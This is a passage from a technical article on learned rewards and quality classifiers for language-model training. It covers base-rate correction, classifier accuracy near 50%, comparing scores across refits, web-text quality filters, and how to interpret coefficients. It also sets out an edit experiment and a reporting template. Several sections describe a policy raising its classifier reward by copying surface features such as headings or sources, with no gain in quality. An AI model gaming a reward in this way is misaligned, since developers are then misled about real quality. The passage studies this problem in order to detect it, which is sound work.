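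The corrected risk needs a base rate, and Xu and Denil had to guess it. To see what a wrong guess does, write t′ for the assumed rate. For output x, the corrected risk multiplies −ln D by t′ · p(x|good) and −ln(1 − D) by p(x) − t′ · p(x|good). The minimum is at

D(x) = t′ · p(x|good)/p(x) = (t′/t) · P(good|x)

If t′ is less than half of the true rate, even an output that is certain to be good scores below 0.5. If t′ is too high, some outputs would need a score above 1, and the classifier tends to pass too many outputs. This fits the results of the lifting task, where the classifier treated nearly everything as failure when the assumed rate was low and nearly everything as success when it was high. It classified both the held-out successes and failures correctly only with an assumed rate of 0.5, which also produced the best policy.

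The formula also casts doubt on one piece of evidence in the paper. As the policy improved, the share of its attempts that the classifier labelled as successes rose and levelled off near 50%, which Xu and Denil take as agreement with the assumed rate. But the average of (t′/t) · P(good|x) over the pool is t′ whatever the true rate is, so a classifier trained with an assumed rate of 50% will tend to label about half the attempts as successes.

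Xu and Denil acknowledge that the rate should rise as the policy improves and leave that to future work. A developer of a language model can grade a small sample every few rounds and update t′. If the reward is ln D, small errors matter less, because t′/t only adds a constant, which cancels when the algorithm compares answers to the same prompt. With −ln(1 − D), which Xu and Denil used, t′/t doesn't cancel.

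### When accuracy near 50% means success

In theory, adversarial training ends when the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's outputs from the exemplars and its accuracy falls to 50%. Accuracy also falls to 50% when the classifier can't detect the differences that matter. Suppose a classifier's only feature is whether an answer has headings. Once the policy uses headings in 75% of its answers, as the exemplars do, the classifier can only guess, even though the share of good answers hasn't changed.

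Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw this ambiguity in practice. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier on written reasoning and uses its logit as the reward. They tracked the reward, the classifier's accuracy and the share of test questions that the policy answered correctly on its first try. In some runs the reward rose or the classifier's accuracy fell with no lasting gain in the share of correct answers. They conclude that classifier accuracy near 50% is meaningful only if that share rises.

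This happened more often when the classifier scored every token, which they attribute to its individual mistakes adding noise to the reward. The table shows the final results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mixed academic questions (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the exemplars only | 70.1% | 48.1% |
| R-AIRL, one score per answer | 85.8% | 48.5% |
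| R-AIRL, a score every 15 tokens | 78.8% | 50.6% |
| R-AIRL, a score for every token | 38.4% | 43.8% |

R-AIRL also deals with good outputs in the pool more directly than Xu and Denil did. It adds policy answers that reach the same final result as the expert's to the exemplars. The background is made up of the other policy answers, plus expert answers in which the researchers inserted errors. On the mathematics questions, a smaller model got 31% correct when the classifier only separated expert answers from policy answers, and 56% when policy answers were sorted by their final result. However, the expert's final result on such questions is almost as good as an answer key, and an essay has no equivalent.

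PARED gives another reason not to rely on the classifier's accuracy. In the run that started from the fine-tuned model and refitted the classifier, AUC was 0.52 at the start and 0.54 near the end, yet the win rate rose from 79.0% to 85.8%. A separate measure of the distance between the policy's features and the exemplars' tripled over the same period. Wiliński and colleagues therefore caution that an AUC near chance doesn't prove that the two distributions match.

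### Comparing scores across rounds

Each refit changes what a score means, so the same answer can score differently from one round to the next. In the headings example, an answer with headings has a logit of ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.41 in the first round and ln(0.75/0.75) = 0 once the policy uses headings as often as the exemplars do. Subtracting a constant doesn't make the scores comparable, because the logit of an answer without headings rises from −0.69 to 0. Ma and colleagues prove for matched pairs that a different pool changes the reward itself, not just its offset.

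A graph of the average reward over training is easy to misread, because the average can rise whether or not the policy's outputs are getting better. With an ideal classifier refitted every round, the average logit of the policy's own outputs is minus the KL divergence of the policy from the exemplars, so it rises towards zero as the policy comes to resemble them.

A fixed reference pool, such as a few thousand outputs saved from the starting model, gives every round the same scale. Write p_ref(x) for how common x is in that pool. Then

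ln[p_E(x)/π_t(x)] + ln[π_t(x)/p_ref(x)] = ln[p_E(x)/p_ref(x)]

The first term is the current classifier's logit. A second classifier, trained to separate the policy's current outputs from the reference pool, estimates the second term. Their sum doesn't depend on the round. For the answer with headings, the sum is 0.41 + 0 in the first round and 0 + 0.41 later. Keeping the first classifier would in theory give the same scale, but PARED's frozen run shows how unreliable an old classifier can become on outputs unlike its training data.

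The two classifiers should use the same features and prompts, and each logit should be corrected in the usual way for unequal set sizes. With matched pairs, the sum of the logits is still comparable only within a prompt.

Language models also provide their own probabilities, which can replace the second classifier when the first one reads the full text. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, build the policy's probability into the classifier:

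D(x) = exp(f(x)) / [exp(f(x)) + π_t(x)]

Here x is one step of reasoning, given the steps before it. The ideal f(x) is ln p_E(x), which doesn't depend on the policy. The reward, the logit of D, is f(x) − ln π_t(x), so it changes as the policy does. A developer who wants to compare rounds should therefore record f and keep the exemplars the same. In AIRL-S the exemplars are correct solutions from a collection that the researchers keep renewing, so even f can shift between rounds.

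A common scale still measures resemblance to the exemplars rather than quality. If the policy has only added sources to its other answers, its average score on the fixed scale rises while the share of good answers stays at 40%. The developer can detect this only by grading a new sample.

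## Reading scores and coefficients

If the two training sets are the same size, a score of D(x) = 0.9 means outputs like x are nine times as common among these exemplars as in this background pool. The ratio doesn't measure how common they are among the exemplars, so an output can score highly without being typical of them.

Suppose 20% of exemplars and 4% of pool outputs are short explanations with a source, while 0.2% of exemplars and 0.005% of pool outputs are dialogues. The density ratio is 5 for the short explanations, so D is 0.83. For the dialogues it is 40, so D is 0.98. Dialogues therefore score higher, although short explanations are 100 times as common among the exemplars.

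That ranking could be right. With a mixed pool and a base rate of 2%, the formula gives the dialogue an 80% chance of being good and the explanation 10%. But the only evidence for dialogues in a set of 500 exemplars is one example, which a curator may have picked by mistake. A pool of 500 would probably contain no dialogues, so the classifier's estimate of the ratio would be a guess.

### What a quality filter keeps

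Web-text quality filters show how far high-scoring text can differ from the exemplars. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford built filters from several curated collections, including OpenOrca (questions with answers from GPT models), KnowledgePile (web text rich in factual knowledge) and ARC-Easy (school science questions). For each collection, they trained a logistic regression to separate its documents from an equal number of ordinary web pages, using a numerical summary of each document's content. They then scored the web pages, kept the top-scoring fraction k, and trained 350-million-parameter language models on those pages.

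They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the curated collection, which is lower when the model predicts the collection's text better. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy, although the filter based on mathematical pages did worse when k became too small. With every collection except ARC-Easy, the loss fell under mild filtering but rose again under strict filtering. It should have kept falling if the filters had worked by finding text like the exemplars. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, some models trained on strictly filtered data predicted the curated text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages did.

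The density ratio explains the curve, because a document can rank highly just by being rare on the web. Suppose there are three kinds of document:

| | Curated set | Web | Density ratio | Top 40% of the web | Top 2% of the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 20% | 2% | 10 | 5% | 100% |
| Explanations | 70% | 38% | 1.8 | 95% | 0% |
| Forum chatter | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 0% | 0% |
| Overlap with the curated set | | 50% | | 75% | 20% |

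The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two percentages for each kind. Removing the chatter brings the web text closer to the curated set. Stricter filtering then removes the explanations, which make up most of the curated set, and the overlap falls to 20%.

To test this account, Nait Saada and colleagues scored the KnowledgePile documents themselves and split them into ten equal bands. As filtering became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top band and rose sharply on the bottom one, and the average over all ten bands followed the U. Strict filtering therefore removes most of the web pages and also raises the loss on curated documents that resemble ordinary web pages.

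They attribute the better benchmark results to the neglected documents being less useful. The higher-scoring bands of KnowledgePile were closer in content to ARC-Easy. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top band improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, while fine-tuning on the whole collection did not. They also tried resampling web pages to match the curated set. With OpenOrca, this gave a lower loss on the curated set than filtering did, but worse benchmark results. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing what is typical of the pool.

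In another experiment, a model trained on filtered text reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained directly on a large "high-quality" set. An earlier filter had selected that set as the top 20% of the web, so the result doesn't show that filtered text is better than a large collection chosen by people.

"Useful" here means useful for particular benchmarks, and no curated collection was best on all of them. Nait Saada and colleagues also tested quality in a broader sense, asking whether training on cleaner text helps a model even on dirtier text. It mostly did when they made text dirtier by shuffling its words, but not when they ranked text by filter score. They suggest that the score reflects similarity of style or subject more than general quality.

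A policy trained on a classifier's logit can drift in the same way when the KL weight is small. If the web column showed the reference model's outputs, the best policy at b = 0.25 would write exercises 98% of the time. A developer who wants outputs like the exemplars should therefore compare the mix of outputs with the mix of exemplars.

### What the exemplars leave out

Filters with different definitions of quality select very different text. On a 2021 web crawl, *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, the two public filters that Reflection AI used for comparison. Only 368 domains were in both filters' top 1,000. Of the documents that at least one filter rated high quality, 10.1% passed both. FineWeb-Edu's top domains included Britannica and NASA, while DCLM's included LiveJournal and Fandom.

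DCLM's exemplars are instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. FineWeb-Edu's filter learned from a language model's ratings of educational value, not from a contrast between exemplars and a pool. The low overlap between their selections shows how much selection depends on the definition of quality, but not how much it would vary between two sets of exemplars chosen under the same definition. Models trained on the two selections had nearly equal average scores on ten benchmarks, 58.4 and 59.0, so a good benchmark result is weak evidence that a filter has found the one right set of documents.

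Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, rebuilt a DCLM-style filter and examined its most extreme scores. Many well-formed texts that read like news articles scored 0%, and many strings of meaningless symbols scored 100%. They were arguing for a rival method and printed only a few examples, so it is unclear how common these errors are. The causes they suggest are still useful because the two errors need different remedies.

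News is common on the web but largely absent from exemplars that consist of questions and answers. Its density ratio is near zero, so a better classifier would give it the same low score. The score would rise only if the exemplars included well-written news. Seo and colleagues suspect that the classifier associated the symbols with the code and mathematics among the exemplars but was too simple to recognise nonsense. A stronger classifier might correct that error, and so might adding such nonsense to the pool.

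### Coefficients, squares and interactions

A coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so with a clean pool and unbiased exemplars, a coefficient of 0.7 means that each extra unit of the feature doubles the odds that an output is good. Squares and interactions make a single coefficient harder to read. Suppose that length L, in hundreds of words, enters the logit as

1.2 · L − 0.3 · L² + 0.8 · L · cites

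where "cites" is 1 if the answer cites a source and 0 if not. Adding 100 words then multiplies the odds by:

| Change in length | Cites no source | Cites a source |
|---|---|---|
| From 100 to 200 words | 1.35 | 3.0 |
| From 300 to 400 words | 0.41 | 0.90 |

The coefficient of 1.2 is the slope at a length of zero for an answer without a source. Taken alone, it suggests a factor of 3.3, which appears nowhere in the table. If the developer measures length from 300 words instead of zero, the same curve has a coefficient of −0.6, so even the sign depends on where the scale starts. It is safer to pick two realistic outputs, calculate both logits with every term, and report the difference. The same method applies to PARED's length coefficients.

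PARED's five topic shares add up to 1, so one can't rise while the other four stay the same. A developer has to ask instead what happens when one topic replaces another.

Coefficients near zero also have a limited meaning. Wiliński and colleagues show that if the exemplars and the policy's answers are weighted equally, PARED's best fit has all coefficients at zero exactly when the two sets have the same averages for the features, their squares and their pairwise products. The two sets could still differ in any other respect, including anything the eight features don't measure.

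### Confounding

A feature that has no effect on quality can still have a large coefficient if it often appears alongside something that does. Suppose half of a policy's answers are careful and half are hasty. Careful answers are good more often and use bullet points more often, but bullet points have no effect on quality.

| Share good | Careful answers | Hasty answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
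| With bullet points | 480 of 800 (60%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |
| Without | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

Among all answers, the odds ratio for bullet points is 2.8, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1.02. Within each group, the odds ratio is 1. Care is a confounder, so the coefficient on bullet points falls to zero if the classifier has a feature that measures care.

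This confounding differs from curators' preference for headings, which makes the exemplars unrepresentative. Here the exemplars can be a random sample of good outputs, and bullet points do help predict which answers are good. They stop predicting quality when the policy starts adding them to hasty answers. A confounded coefficient can therefore do harm in a reward even if it is harmless in a filter that sorts existing outputs.

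### Why a coefficient can change without confounding

A feature's coefficient can also change when a developer adds a second feature that is unrelated to the first. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. Answers cite sources equally often in both groups, and in each group citing a source multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 6.

| Prompts | Good, with a source | Good, without one | Odds ratio | Ratio of the shares |
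|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96% | 80% | 6 | 1.2 |
| Hard | 60% | 20% | 6 | 3 |
| All | 78% | 50% | 3.5 | 1.56 |

With a clean pool, the coefficient for citing a source is 1.79 in a classifier that takes prompt difficulty as an input and 1.27 in one that doesn't. Neither is wrong, and difficulty isn't a confounder, because it is unrelated to citing sources. The coefficients differ because the overall odds ratio comes from averaged probabilities, and odds don't average in the same way, a property called non-collapsibility.

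In Pearce's invented cohort, men and women are equally exposed, so sex can't confound the result. Adjusting for sex still moves the odds ratio from 2.43 to 2.50, while the risk ratio stays at 2.00. The ratio from a mixed pool therefore doesn't shift in this way. With a clean pool, the shift is small when good outputs are rare. If the shares without a source were 2% and 0.2% instead of 80% and 20%, the overall odds ratio would be 5.8.

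Researchers often test for confounding by checking whether an estimate changes when they add a variable, but Pearce warns that this can mislead them when they use odds ratios. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't compare coefficients between two classifiers with different features. Average probabilities are easier to compare. The developer calculates each output's corrected probability twice, first as if the output cited a source and then as if it didn't, and averages each set. In the example, both classifiers give averages of 78% with a source and 50% without one.

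### An edit experiment

None of these calculations shows that adding a feature improves an output. To find out, the developer has to change the feature and see whether people prefer the result.

A language model can make the edits, but it may change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that also corrects typos when asked to change a text's sentiment. Comparing the original with the edited version would then measure the effect of both changes. The paper's solution is to edit twice. To test headings, the model adds headings to an answer that has none, then removes them from the new version. The developer compares the two edited versions, both with typos corrected. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the feature being tested.

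RATE measures the effect on a reward, not on quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double edits to vary length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, then collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. They compared the majority verdict with the choices of reward models trained on preferences and of language models acting as judges. The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but reward models contradicted the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, reward models contradicted it on more than half. A reward model's strong preference is therefore not proof of a bias, and only the human verdicts could show that reward models mostly agreed with people about lists but not about jargon.

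A bias can also run in an unexpected direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing short and long versions of each correct answer with a wrong answer. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long, but several newer ones chose it less often, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for length. When the correct answers are known, as in this test, the developer doesn't need human judges.

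For an exemplar-trained reward, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the current policy's answers that lack the feature. Training will push the policy to add it to answers like these, and Reber and colleagues point out that adding a feature can have a different effect from removing it.
2. Edit each answer twice, and check that the feature changed while facts and length did not.
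3. Show each pair to three judges in random order, without scores or any sign of which version has the feature. Ask which answer is better overall and which has the better content, because judges may like headings as much as the curators did.
4. Score both versions with the classifier, and compare the change in score with the judges' verdicts.

In the headings example, the classifier would raise the logit by about 1.10 whenever an edit added headings. If judges preferred the version with headings in 50 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval would run from 40% to 60%, so a small benefit or harm would still be possible. If they preferred it in 200 of 400 pairs, the interval would narrow to 45% to 55%. The developer could then reasonably remove headings from the classifier's inputs or cancel their coefficient.

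### A reporting template

Readers can interpret a score only if they know how the developer built and tested the classifier. The right-hand column shows a report for an invented classifier with the numbers used earlier:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source of exemplars | Who picked them, from what, by what rule, and how many failed regrading | 500 answers that two curators picked from three months of policy outputs, before any filter; 10 of 100 failed regrading |
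| Background pool | Where it came from, and whether it is clean or mixed | Ungraded answers from the same policy to the same prompts; mixed |
| Ratio | n1 to n0, in the data and in each training batch | 500 to 500; 1:1 in each batch |
| Base rate | The estimate, its interval, and the policy and prompts it applies to | 2% (1.0% to 3.9%), from 400 graded answers by the current policy |
| Correction | The formula, and what a typical score means after it | t · (n0/n1) · exp(s); D = 0.9 becomes 18% (9% to 35%) |
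| Test population | Which outputs, how the developer chose them, who graded them, and the result | The same 400 random answers, graded blind; AUC 0.80 (0.61 to 0.99) |

If the developer reports coefficients, the template should also include the full list of features, their units and zero points, and the result of any edit experiment. After each refit, the developer should update the entries for the pool, the ratio, the base rate and the test results, even if the exemplars haven't changed.
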